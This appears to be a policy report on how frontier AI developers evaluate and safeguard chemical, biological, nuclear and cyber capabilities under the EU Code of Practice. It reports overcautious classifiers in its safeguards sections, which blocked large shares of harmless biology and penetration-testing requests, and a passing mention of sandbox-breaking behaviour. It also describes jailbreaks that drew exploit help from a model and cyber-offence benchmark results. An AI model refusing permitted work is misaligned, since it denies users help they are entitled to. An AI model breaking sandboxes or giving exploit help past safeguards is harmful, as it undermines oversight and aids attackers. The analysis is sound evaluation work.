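There is less public evidence on chemical weapons than on biological ones. Experts who tried to get dangerous help from Mythos 5 rated it at or near specialist level in a few areas. They also found that it made arithmetic mistakes and stated invented figures as confidently as real ones. A trained chemist might catch these errors but a beginner might not, so the model may help experts more than its average score suggests, and beginners less.

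The chemical trial had seven chemists with the model and three without. Suppose five of the seven had succeeded (71%) and one of the three (33%). If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear about a third of the time. Anthropic used graded scores, which contain more information than success or failure, but a trial of ten people can reliably detect only very large effects.

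In a post on the forum LessWrong, MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's conclusions about the later model Mythos 5.1 and asked the company to run larger human trials, develop new CB-2 tests with outside organisations and commission independent risk assessments. This is good advice, because the CB-2 decision is the closest call Anthropic has to make about weapons and it rests on the smallest studies. Anthropic has the money to train such a model, so it can also afford to pay more than ten chemists.

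### Why companies added biological safeguards before they were sure

Companies have mostly dealt with this uncertainty by acting before the evidence was complete. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, for Claude Opus 4. NBC DFW reported that the company had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that would require them. Anthropic said it wanted the protections ready before it needed them and expected to improve them through use.

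Its small trials, which according to Zhang and colleagues showed notable uplift in acquiring biological weapons, also played a part. OpenAI and Google increased their precautions in 2025 too. Hindustan Times reports that all three companies could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons, and that results such as the VCT scores influenced the decisions.

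This was sensible, because a missing filter could contribute to an epidemic, which would be worse than annoying some biologists and perhaps slowing down useful research with an unnecessary one. A signatory of the Code would have struggled to justify waiting, because the safety margin must allow for tests that understate a model's abilities.

Safeguards have since become more specific. Anthropic released the model behind Mythos 5 to the public as Claude Fable 5, with new filters that restrict advanced biological research. It also planned to give vetted scientists access to the model's full biological capabilities.

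A company that puts the safeguards for a threshold in place early has less reason to find out whether its model has crossed that threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that it may go into less detail on this question in such cases, because its decision no longer depends on the answer. But the answer still matters if somebody steals the model or gets past the filters. The AI Office could reasonably ask for a proper estimate of what the model can do without its safeguards, since the Code requires companies to compare the risk with and without them.

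### Nuclear and radiological weapons

An ordinary company can't write a good set of questions about nuclear weapons, because its staff aren't allowed to know which details are both secret and important. They also couldn't tell whether a model's detailed answer about weapon design was right. Asking an outside physicist wouldn't help much, because one with the right clearance wouldn't be allowed to discuss it.

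It is also hard to judge how much knowledge matters. Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, a summary of a story in the magazine *WIRED*, points out that the original science is 80 years old and that North Korea built a bomb without a chatbot. North Korea had a government, factories and many years to do it. A small group without fissile material might barely improve its chances even with perfect instructions, but a state that already has facilities could gain more from a model that solves engineering problems. A test that only measures whether a beginner could build a bomb would miss the help a model could give such a state.

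Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Getting the material is less of an obstacle than it is for a nuclear bomb, because hospitals and industry use radioactive sources. These weapons would probably kill far fewer people than a nuclear bomb, though they could make an area unusable and cause a lot of fear.

Anthropic said the sensitivity of nuclear information makes these risks hard to evaluate for "a private company acting alone", as quoted in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025). It therefore worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear stockpile. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported in November 2024 on tests in which the agency's experts tried to get dangerous nuclear or radiological information out of Claude. According to Briefly,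 they tested successive models on servers approved for top-secret information.

In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had also worked with the NNSA and American national laboratories to develop a classifier, a program that sorts nuclear conversations into concerning and harmless ones. Anthropic was already using it on real conversations with Claude. FedScoop reported that the developers had started from the NNSA's list of warning signs and tested the classifier on more than 300 artificial prompts. It classified 96% of them correctly.

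That leaves about a dozen mistakes in 300 prompts. Real attackers may also write differently from the people or programs that produced the prompts. More importantly, the classifier detects what a conversation is about and can't measure how much a model would help somebody who got past it.

The proxy tests that the Code suggests might use unclassified problems from general physics or engineering, but it is hard to know whether these problems require the same skills as weapons work. A government laboratory could check this by giving the same six models a secret test and an open one. If the models ranked in roughly the same order on both, companies could use the open test more often and return to the laboratory when a model did unusually well. The laboratory would have to reveal only that the open test works.

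### What the AI Office is allowed to see

For an American company, the national security exception, which lets a signatory redact its Model Report, would most obviously apply to classified results from the NNSA. Measure 7.7 of the Code, as given on the Future of Life Institute's page, allows these redactions only when they are "required", so a company can't remove an embarrassing result just because it relates to national security in some general way.

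The company could probably still report who tested the model, when, which version they used, whether that version had its safeguards, and whether the conclusion supported a release. Governments sometimes classify even a conclusion. But if a company leaves out all of this, the AI Office should ask which law requires the omission.

The Code has no national security exception for the Framework. A company can't be expected to break American secrecy law to satisfy a voluntary code, so in practice it has to describe any nuclear risk tier in unclassified terms.

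The EU has limited powers over national security, which Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves as the sole responsibility of each member state. Article 2(3) of the AI Act preserves the states' powers in this area, and the Act doesn't cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. These limits don't exempt commercial models from the rules on systemic risk. The AI Office can ask OpenAI or Mistral AI how they assess nuclear misuse, because the Office is regulating a product on the EU market.

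The AI Office can't order France, the only EU country with nuclear weapons, to lend it weapons scientists or share secret test questions. The Commission inspects civil nuclear material under the Euratom Treaty, the EU's separate nuclear agreement, but accounting for uranium in power stations takes different skills from judging a model's advice on weapon design. The AI Office therefore depends on member states that choose to help, or on what the American government tells it about American companies' models.

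### Do the risk tiers cover all four kinds of weapon?

Like OpenAI's published tiers and METR's template, Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds leave out nuclear and radiological weapons. The threshold behind Anthropic's 2025 safeguards covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic says it still assesses all four threats under its Frontier Compliance Framework, but the framework may not have a nuclear tier.

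A company could defend having tiers only for biological and chemical weapons by pointing out that the Code lists CBRN as one risk. It could add that the Code asks for effort proportionate to the danger, and that nuclear weapons are out of reach for nearly everyone.

The better reading is that this isn't enough. The company has to justify how its tiers keep the whole risk acceptable, and a test of virology skills can't measure help with a nuclear weapon. The Code also asks signatories to interpret their commitments in light of the purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risks.

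The claim that nuclear risk is remote supports a simple tier, because a single level and a short test would be enough if models are nowhere near giving significant nuclear help. The company could define the level without using secret information, for example as the point at which a qualified government laboratory concludes that the model would significantly help a state or group to build a weapon. For radiological weapons, the company could probably use an ordinary test with outside experts, because much less of the knowledge is secret.

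Smaller companies, and those outside the United States, may have no laboratory to turn to. The AI Office could ask France or another willing government to check a proxy test that every company could use. Until then, the Office could accept a written explanation from a company with no nuclear tier, provided the company has tested its model in some way and commits to act if the results change.

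## How can a model's ability to help cyberattacks be measured?

Evaluators can test a model's ability to hack much more directly than its ability to help make weapons, because they can build a copy of a computer network and let the model attack it. They usually know within hours whether the attack worked, and the copy contains nothing of value. As a result, there is good evidence about what models can do in a test, but much less about how often the same skill would get a criminal into a hospital's network, or how much damage the break-in would do.

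### Security puzzles

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A computer can check the answer, so scoring is quick. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the institute's tests, explains that AISI largely skipped the graded question sets common in 2023 and went straight to these challenges, partly because it often has only a short time with a model before release.

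Before April 2025, no model could solve AISI's expert-level puzzles. Mythos Preview, the first of Anthropic's Mythos models, succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

AISI also estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports an initial estimate that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, revised by February 2026 to every 4.7 months. The revision raised the estimated growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

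AISI's puzzles are no longer hard enough to measure how capable Mythos Preview is. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a low limit on how much text it could process. It presumably passed the eight-hour cyber tier in METR's template, so a company that copied the template would now need a higher tier and a different test.

Other tests have also become too easy. Anthropic has dropped CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, because models were scoring too close to the maximum. Epoch AI, a research organisation, thinks tests that had become too easy contributed to a dispute over whether Mythos Preview was overhyped. Newer tests showed that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits, though the two had looked about equally good on several of the early benchmarks.

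Even a hard puzzle leaves out much of an attack, because it usually tests one skill at a time and someone has made sure it can be solved.

### Flaws in real software

A more realistic test uses software that people actually run. The model may have to find a flaw, write an exploit for a flaw it is given, or do both.

Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test gives the model about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects, without clues about where the flaws are. The model gets the lowest grade above zero if it makes a program crash by corrupting its memory, and the top grade if it takes control of what the program does next. In the Firefox test, the model receives crashes that an earlier Claude model already found in an old version of the browser, and has to turn one into an exploit that steals a secret.

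The table combines results for Claude Opus 5 and earlier models with those for Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). All the models were tested without their cyber safeguards.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, found at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| OSS-Fuzz, number of targets fully controlled | 0 | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Firefox, working exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 | 245 |

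Opus 5 and the two Mythos models are about equally good at finding flaws, but the Mythos models are much better at exploiting them. A company that measured only discovery would have seen no progress between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The distinction also matters for the balance between attack and defence, because an intruder can do little with a flaw without an exploit, while a programmer can often repair the flaw without writing one.

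Models have improved very quickly at producing exploits. Anthropic reported that in an earlier version of the Firefox experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. But the test runs without the browser's sandbox, the barrier that separates a hijacked web page from the rest of the computer, and a real attacker would need a way through that too. The test also can't measure much further improvement, because Mythos 5.1 scores 98%.

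ExploitBench is harder. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages, and leaves several of V8's normal protections switched on. The model receives the vulnerable version and the patch that repairs it, and tries to progress through 16 steps, from causing a crash to gaining full control. Software checks each exploit several times with the memory rearranged, so the model can't pass by memorising an address. Mythos 5.1 achieved full control in 222 of 410 runs, or 54%. Ten weeks later Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, which almost reaches the maximum score on this test as well.

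ExploitGym, a collection of 869 real flaws in open-source programs, V8 and the core of the Linux operating system, leaves more room for higher scores. Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of them (39%), according to thezvi, who points out that some can't be solved at all, so it's unclear exactly how far the model is from the maximum. Anthropic's scoring also has a weakness, at least in the Mythos 5.1 results, because the model being tested judges whether its own exploit used the intended flaw.

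Another problem with testing a model on known flaws is that it may have read about them in training. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. Finding new flaws is better evidence, because a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody had found. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) quotes a Mozilla engineer who said that the model roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in searches of Firefox's code. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. Both are customers' reports rather than controlled experiments.

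### Attacks on simulated networks

An exploit gets an intruder past one obstacle, but most attacks involve many. To test whether a model can carry out a whole attack, AISI uses cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the model has to reach a particular goal.

| Range | What the model faces | Results |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A company network with 32 linked steps, about 20 hours' work for a human | Mythos Preview solved it in 3 of 10 attempts, a later version of the same model in 6 of 10, and Opus 5 in 8 of 10 |
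| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | The later Mythos Preview solved it in 3 of 10 attempts; Mythos 5 and Opus 5 failed |
| Doing Life | Similar to The Last Ones, with antivirus software on every machine and other basic defences | Unsolved when AISI tested Opus 5, which reached step 22 of 23 |
| Zero Energy | Stronger defences, and no route that the designers had planted | GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed; GPT-5.6 Sol never did |

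AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, the newest of these ranges. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The model succeeded twelve times in a row, so its true success rate in this setting is probably at least 78%. A model with a lower rate would have less than a 5% chance of such a run.

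How the models succeeded may matter more than their score. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. The price of a successful run also fell quickly. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a typical successful run with GPT-6 Astra cost $429, about two and a half times as much as with GPT-6.2 Astra. The cheapest cost about $50.

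Like Zero Energy, the other ranges are small and have no defenders. The model starts inside the network, so it doesn't have to choose a victim or break in. AISI's software records suspicious activity but doesn't act on it, so setting off alarms doesn't lower a model's score.

AISI could use the records it already keeps to measure stealth, by reporting how far each model got before the first alarm that a competent security team would have acted on. This would take little extra work and would distinguish stealthy models from easily detected ones, but it wouldn't show how a model would behave if it were told it was being monitored.

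CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, already includes monitoring that responds to the attack and simulated employees who vary in how careful they are. Mythos 5 solved 47.0% of a selection of nine challenges, and Opus 5 solved 33.7%. The challenges differ from AISI's, so the defences may not be the reason for the lower scores. Because there are only nine challenges, mastering one more would raise a model's score by 11 percentage points.

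Some evidence also comes from real networks. Anthropic and American intelligence agencies tried Mythos on sensitive government systems. The US senator Mark Warner told a hearing that, according to the agencies' leaders, Mythos had got into almost all the classified systems they examined within hours. But Mediafax's *Modelul AI Mythos de la Anthropic a identificat vulnerabilități în sisteme clasificate* reports that an American official said finding weaknesses so quickly doesn't mean the model exploited them at the same speed. The two accounts differ on how quickly Mythos exploited the weaknesses, which matters most, and the agencies' results are secret.

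### From a test score to an estimate of risk

To estimate risk, a company has to combine the model's skill with assumptions about who would attack, how often, and how much damage they would do. A simple version is:

expected yearly damage = groups × attempts per group × success rate × damage per success

Suppose 50 criminal groups each make 4 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success causes €20 million of damage. The groups make 200 attempts and succeed 10 times, so the expected damage is €200 million a year. If a new model raises the success rate to 8%, they succeed 16 times and the expected damage rises to €320 million.

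The company then has to explain where the 8% comes from. For example, a group might have a 10% chance of getting into a network unnoticed and, once inside, a 50% chance of reaching something valuable. The overall chance is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. If a model raises the second number to 80%, the overall chance becomes 8%. Even a model that never failed once inside would raise the overall chance only to 10%, and the damage to €400 million. A model could therefore get a perfect score on Zero Energy and still increase the risk fairly modestly, as long as it doesn't also help the group get in, which is doubtful given the results on exploits.

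The number of attempts could matter far more than the success rate. Four attempts a year might be realistic for a group that depends on a few skilled people. If the model did most of the work and each group made 40 attempts instead, the expected damage would be €2 billion even at the original 5% success rate. A test that measures only success rates would not capture this increase. The cost and length of a run partly indicate how far an attacker could scale up, so companies have good reason to report them.

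The €20 million is an average, and a few very large attacks can account for most of it. If one success in 100 caused €5 billion of damage, perhaps because it spread through software that thousands of companies use, the average would rise to about €70 million and the estimate for sixteen successes to about €1.1 billion. The Code's definition of cyber offence concerns large-scale attacks, so a company that ignores rare disasters misses much of what it is supposed to assess.

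SaferAI, a French non-profit, has built nine much more detailed models of cyberattacks along these lines. It asked human experts, and language models standing in for experts, how scores on two hacking benchmarks would change the number of attackers, how many attacks they attempt, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. This is a good way to make assumptions visible, but estimating real-world risk from benchmark scores still depends on judgement. Few well-documented attacks are available to check the estimates against, and experts who read the same reports may share the same mistakes. The method also stops working once AI models score close to the maximum on a benchmark, because the estimated risk then levels off even if the real risk keeps rising.

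These estimates are more useful for comparing assumptions than for predicting next year's losses. The AI Office could ask each company which assumption changes its result most and what evidence supports it. In the example above, a company should put more work into estimating the number of attempts than into refining the 8%.

Software makers could also use the model to remove flaws. If this lowered attackers' success rate to 4%, the expected damage would be €160 million, less than before the model existed. That outcome depends on whether software makers remove the flaws before attackers exploit them.

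### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had reported after audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. Without those audits, the flaws might have remained until an attacker found them.

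But word leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to write exploits before website owners could install the fixes. TechTarget reported in its *PHP2Shell postmortem* that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, though SC Media UK found no reports of mass exploitation.

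A fix helps attackers as well as defenders, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what was wrong. ExploitBench gives a model the vulnerable program and the patch, which is nearly what such an attacker would have. A high score therefore suggests that website owners will have less time to install a fix before attackers can exploit the flaw. In the PHP case, website owners had enough time to avoid a disaster in the first five days. This might be because they reacted quickly, because the flaws were hard to exploit at scale, or because capable attackers had other plans.

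### Do defenders or attackers gain more?

Software makers have some advantages. They have the source code, can search it before release, and can remove a flaw from every future copy. Mozilla's engineer said each round of work with successive Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox. Defenders also don't necessarily need the most dangerous model. When AISI used several models to look for weaknesses in a copy of its own systems, each found something worth fixing.

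Defenders can also get a head start. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies and maintainers of critical software, and said the model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws. thezvi supports this approach in *Claude Mythos #2* and considers every alternative much worse.

Others think restricting access holds back most defenders. When the US government told Anthropic to limit foreign citizens' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, more than 100 security experts and industry representatives signed a letter asking it to reconsider. Chris Boehm of Zero Networks, quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), argued that a tool available to only 200 organisations barely helps the industry. His company sells security products, but the point is fair, because a regional hospital isn't going to be among the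 first 200.

The main reason to think models will favor attackers is the work that remains after somebody finds a flaw. A person has to write a fix, check that it doesn't break anything, and install it on every machine. Endor Labs, another security vendor, asked Fable 5 to repair vulnerable code. The repaired code passed functionality tests 59.8% of the time but security tests only 19.0% of the time. Fable 5 hands some cyber requests to an older model, so the test may understate what Mythos 5 could do. Still, if models remain better at breaking software than at repairing it, the backlog of unrepaired flaws will grow.

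Defenders who started late also have little time to catch up. AISI thinks open-weight models with abilities comparable to those seen in Zero Energy may appear in 2027, which would end developers' control over who gets them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to install fixes within hours and to review any cyber risk assessment made in 2025 or earlier.

Both sides are probably right about different targets. Firefox can update itself on millions of computers in days, so finding its flaws early is a clear gain. A factory may run a machine for 20 years on software that nobody maintains, so a new flaw there helps only the attacker. Over the next year or two, unmaintained machines seem the bigger worry, because models are improving much faster than factories replace machines.

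### Where should a cyber risk tier lie?

A tier that triggers heavy restrictions should be set fairly high if defenders gain more from models than attackers do, so that ordinary programmers can keep using them to find and repair flaws. If attackers gain more, the tier should be lower, perhaps at the point where a model can reliably write exploits for flaws that software makers have only just patched. In that case, waiting until a model can run a whole attack by itself would be too late, because a competent criminal needs help with only some of the steps.

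The leading companies' tiers for cyber capabilities differ a lot. Anthropic's compliance framework has two. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known attack methods but still needs people for a large operation. A Tier 2 model runs operations "completely and autonomously", develops new offensive methods and adapts to keep its access. Anthropic put both Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 in Tier 1, but acknowledged that Mythos 5.1 was getting closer to Tier 2.

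OpenAI rates its strongest models higher than Anthropic rates its own. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, was OpenAI's first model to reach "critical" cyber capability, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, also reached that level. The higher ratings don't prove that OpenAI's models are more dangerous, because a model can qualify as critical in either of two ways, whereas Anthropic's Tier 2 requires several abilities at once.

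Anthropic's Tier 1 is too broad. It covers both a model that gives useful advice about known attacks and one that wrote working Firefox exploits in 98% of attempts. Anthropic sensibly added safeguards for Mythos 5.1 without waiting for Tier 2, but the purpose of tiers is to decide in advance when to add safeguards.

A better scale would have a level in between, with conditions that an outsider could check. A model might reach it if, without human help and for less than $1,000 a run, it can either turn most newly published patches into working exploits within a day or take over a hardened but unmonitored network in at least half of its attempts. Finding flaws in source code wouldn't count, because defenders gain most from that ability. GPT-6.2 Astra would probably meet the network condition already, although AISI would have to repeat Zero Energy without the accidental head start to be sure.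 The level above could require success against people actively trying to stop the attack, which the public tests have barely begun to measure.

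## What safeguards must stand between a dangerous capability and its misuse?

A company can release a model that has reached a high risk tier if its safeguards keep the remaining risk acceptable. Commitment 5 of the Code covers safeguards against misuse by customers, and Commitment 6 covers protection against theft. A company needs both, because a thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the company's filters, and protecting the weights does little good when paying customers can get the same dangerous help from the model.

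### What counts as an adequate safeguard?

Under Measure 5.1, as given on the Future of Life Institute's page, safeguards must be "appropriate", which includes holding up well enough against people who try to get around them. The company must also take into account how it releases the model. The Code lists eight examples without making any of them compulsory. These four matter most for cyberattacks and weapons:

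| Safeguard | How it works | Does it survive if anyone can download the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | The company removes dangerous material before the model learns from it | Partly, because users can supply or train in what is missing |
| Refusal training | The model learns to decline certain requests | Poorly, because further training can undo it |
| Input and output filters | Separate software checks requests and answers | No, because users can run the model without the software |
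| Staged access | Only vetted users get the riskiest abilities | No |

Filtering is the only one of the four safeguards meant to keep the model from learning something dangerous. The Code's example is removing data that could teach the model bad habits, such as writing out reasoning that misrepresents how it reached its answer, but a company could also remove papers on making a virus spread more easily. However, vaccine researchers need some of the same papers, and a model that can search the web may find what the company left out. Filtering is even less useful against cyberattacks, because finding a flaw in a program mostly requires understanding code, which a programming assistant also needs to do.

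Refusal training takes few resources and works well against casual misuse. It is weaker against users who try to persuade the model to comply, because that same model decides whether to refuse. This is one reason companies add separate filters.

The Code doesn't specify how robust safeguards must be. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concedes that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past its safeguards. Anthropic is drafting a scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it.

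The AI Office could use a similar approach to interpret Measure 5.1. A technique that unlocks a whole class of dangerous abilities should count as a failure of the safeguards even if only a few people know about it, but a trick that gets a model to explain one well-known flaw shouldn't.

### How a filter decides what to block

The filters are usually classifiers, which are smaller AI models like the one Anthropic uses for nuclear conversations. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company builds one. Staff write rules, with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and ask experts inside and outside the company to comment. They use the rules to produce training examples, train the classifier on them, and check that it still catches harmful requests.

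The classifier then checks both requests and answers for dangerous content, because an innocent-looking question can produce a dangerous reply. If it finds any, the system passes the request to a weaker model. For Fable 5.2, biology requests go to Claude Opus 5 and cyber requests go to the older Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 is a sensible choice for cyber requests because it wrote far fewer working Firefox exploits than Opus 5 when Anthropic tested both without safeguards.

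Some mistakes are unavoidable, and because attackers are rare, most of the people a classifier blocks will be innocent. Suppose that 100 out of a million biology conversations come from people who intend harm. A classifier that catches 99% of these and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest will stop 99 dangerous conversations and about 20,000 harmless ones, so only about one block in 200 is correct. Relaxing the classifier so that it catches 90% and wrongly blocks 0.2% would reduce the number of harmless conversations blocked to about 2,000, but raise the number of dangerous ones missed from one to ten.

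For biological weapons, stopping nine additional dangerous conversations probably justifies annoying 18,000 users. The trade-off is harder in cybersecurity because some of the blocked users are trying to repair flaws, and the flaws they can't repair are also a risk.

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are very likely harmless, and calls these a safety margin. Someone who gets slightly past a classifier then usually gets help only with requests in that margin.

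### What the mistakes cost biologists and security staff

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, but that average was a poor guide for people working in biology. In a small test published that month, seconds0 gave the model 120 harmless multiple-choice questions, and the classifier blocked 43 of them. It blocked all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of the 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics.

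In August Anthropic retrained the classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology blocks. Doctors and students benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Such work is hard to distinguish from weapons work by topic alone. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on a toxic part of snake venom.

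Biology blocks fell by about a further 40% from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, and cyber blocks by about 60%, according to Help Net Security. If nothing else changed in between, Fable 5.2 makes about 9 biology blocks for every 100 that Fable 5 made at launch. But it still blocks most biology research tasks, as well as penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

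A company can reduce the number of requests its classifier blocks by making it more accurate or by allowing more. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that false alarms in cybersecurity fell by 60% partly because the company began to let users search for flaws, though not write exploits. That is a sensible line, since defenders gain most from finding flaws. The AI Office should still ask for the share of dangerous requests that each version misses. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as its predecessor's, but this is the company's own assessment.

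Companies also have reason to fear missing one dangerous request more than wrongly blocking thousands of harmless ones. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government put export controls on it because Amazon researchers had got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. Although Anthropic found that much weaker models could produce the same demonstration, it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts routine coding and debugging more often.

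No regulator has shut down a model for refusing to help biologists, but one of the Code's recitals does encourage targeted methods that reduce biological risk without unduly reducing medical usefulness. It also notes that these methods take more work.

### One model, two levels of access

Staged access can reduce the burden on legitimate experts. The Code's examples include limiting a model to vetted users and widening access gradually as the company learns how people use it.

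Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published on 9 November 2026, announced two products with the same underlying model and the same price. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.2 is for organisations that apply through one of two verification programmes, one for security teams and one for life scientists. The safeguards make little difference to most other work. For example, on a test of scientific computing tasks reported in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%.

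As a middle option, large customers outside the cyber programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans their code for flaws and tracks repairs. They get the model's help with this defensive work but cannot ask it for whatever they like. This could help a regional hospital, if it can afford the product.

Vetting can fail if an approved organisation employs a dishonest person or has its passwords stolen, and Anthropic says it has seen attempted misuse involving customers' stolen credentials. Governments can also decide who gets access. When the export controls ended, the US government first approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners. A European power company may therefore need US government approval to use a tool to defend its network.

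Staged access also helps only if the company uses the extra time to build better safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic made a public release less than three months after it had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. The company says it doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before launch.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, describes this as a hold until the misuse classifiers improve. Models already on sale, including Fable 5.2, are unaffected. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the company's measures, Amodei (2026) argues that whether people can misuse a model depends on the safeguards its developers choose and how they test them. In *On Dario’s Second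 Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi considers Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate but accepts that for today's systems, safeguards solve most problems in practice.

Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. This is mostly right, since under Measure 4.2 the company judges whether poor filters make the risk unacceptable. Tech Trenches also objects that outsiders can't check the dates. That complaint is weaker in the EU, because Anthropic must notify the Commission of a planned model above the computation threshold. Anthropic could answer much of the criticism by publishing the test results that would end the pause.

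### Who is the thief?

To protect against theft, a company first sets a Security Goal that names the attackers it intends to keep out. The goal must cover outside attackers who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company should expect given its models' current and near-future capabilities.

The Code defines the outside attack as roughly what ten experienced security professionals could manage in several months with up to €1 million, major infrastructure for cyberattacks and no existing access to the company. Over four months, the budget would be at most €25,000 per person per month, so this is a criminal group with substantial but not lavish funding.

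The definition closely follows RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which the Code mentions as guidance. RAND describes five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger attacker. The first two deal with amateurs and with professionals looking for easy targets. The others compare like this:

| RAND level | Attacker it should stop | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, similar to the Code's baseline | Criminal groups and insiders | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
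| 4 | A leading state's ordinary operations | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state's top priorities | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

A state can do things that money alone can't buy, such as placing an agent in a company years in advance, tampering with equipment before delivery, intercepting communications, or ordering a data centre on its territory to cooperate. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach the fifth security level, and that doing so would require help from national security agencies.

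The Code doesn't name states among the threats a signatory must plan for, but "other expected threat actors" must surely include them for the strongest models. Anthropic cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes, which a frontier model could speed up. Nobody has perfect protection against the fifth level, so the AI Office can't reasonably expect it, but it can expect a company with one of the strongest models to explain how far its protection exceeds the baseline.

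The baseline is also becoming outdated because it measures attackers in human effort. The median run in which GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's simulated network cost $168, so $1 million would pay for almost 6,000 runs at that price. Ten professionals with a model like that can presumably do much more than the ten the drafters had in mind in 2025.

### Locks, keys and colleagues

Appendix 4 of the Code lists the protections. Some are ordinary good practice, such as multi-factor authentication, prompt software updates and filters against fraudulent emails. Others are specific to model weights. The company must keep a register of every device and place where it stores them, and get an alert if someone copies them to a device it doesn't manage. It must encrypt the weights in transit and, as appropriate, in storage, with the keys on a dedicated security chip.

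Encryption alone can't fully protect a model's weights, because a computer has to decrypt them to run the model. The Code therefore has companies decrypt the weights only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off and, where appropriate, use hardware that protects data even while the computer is using it.

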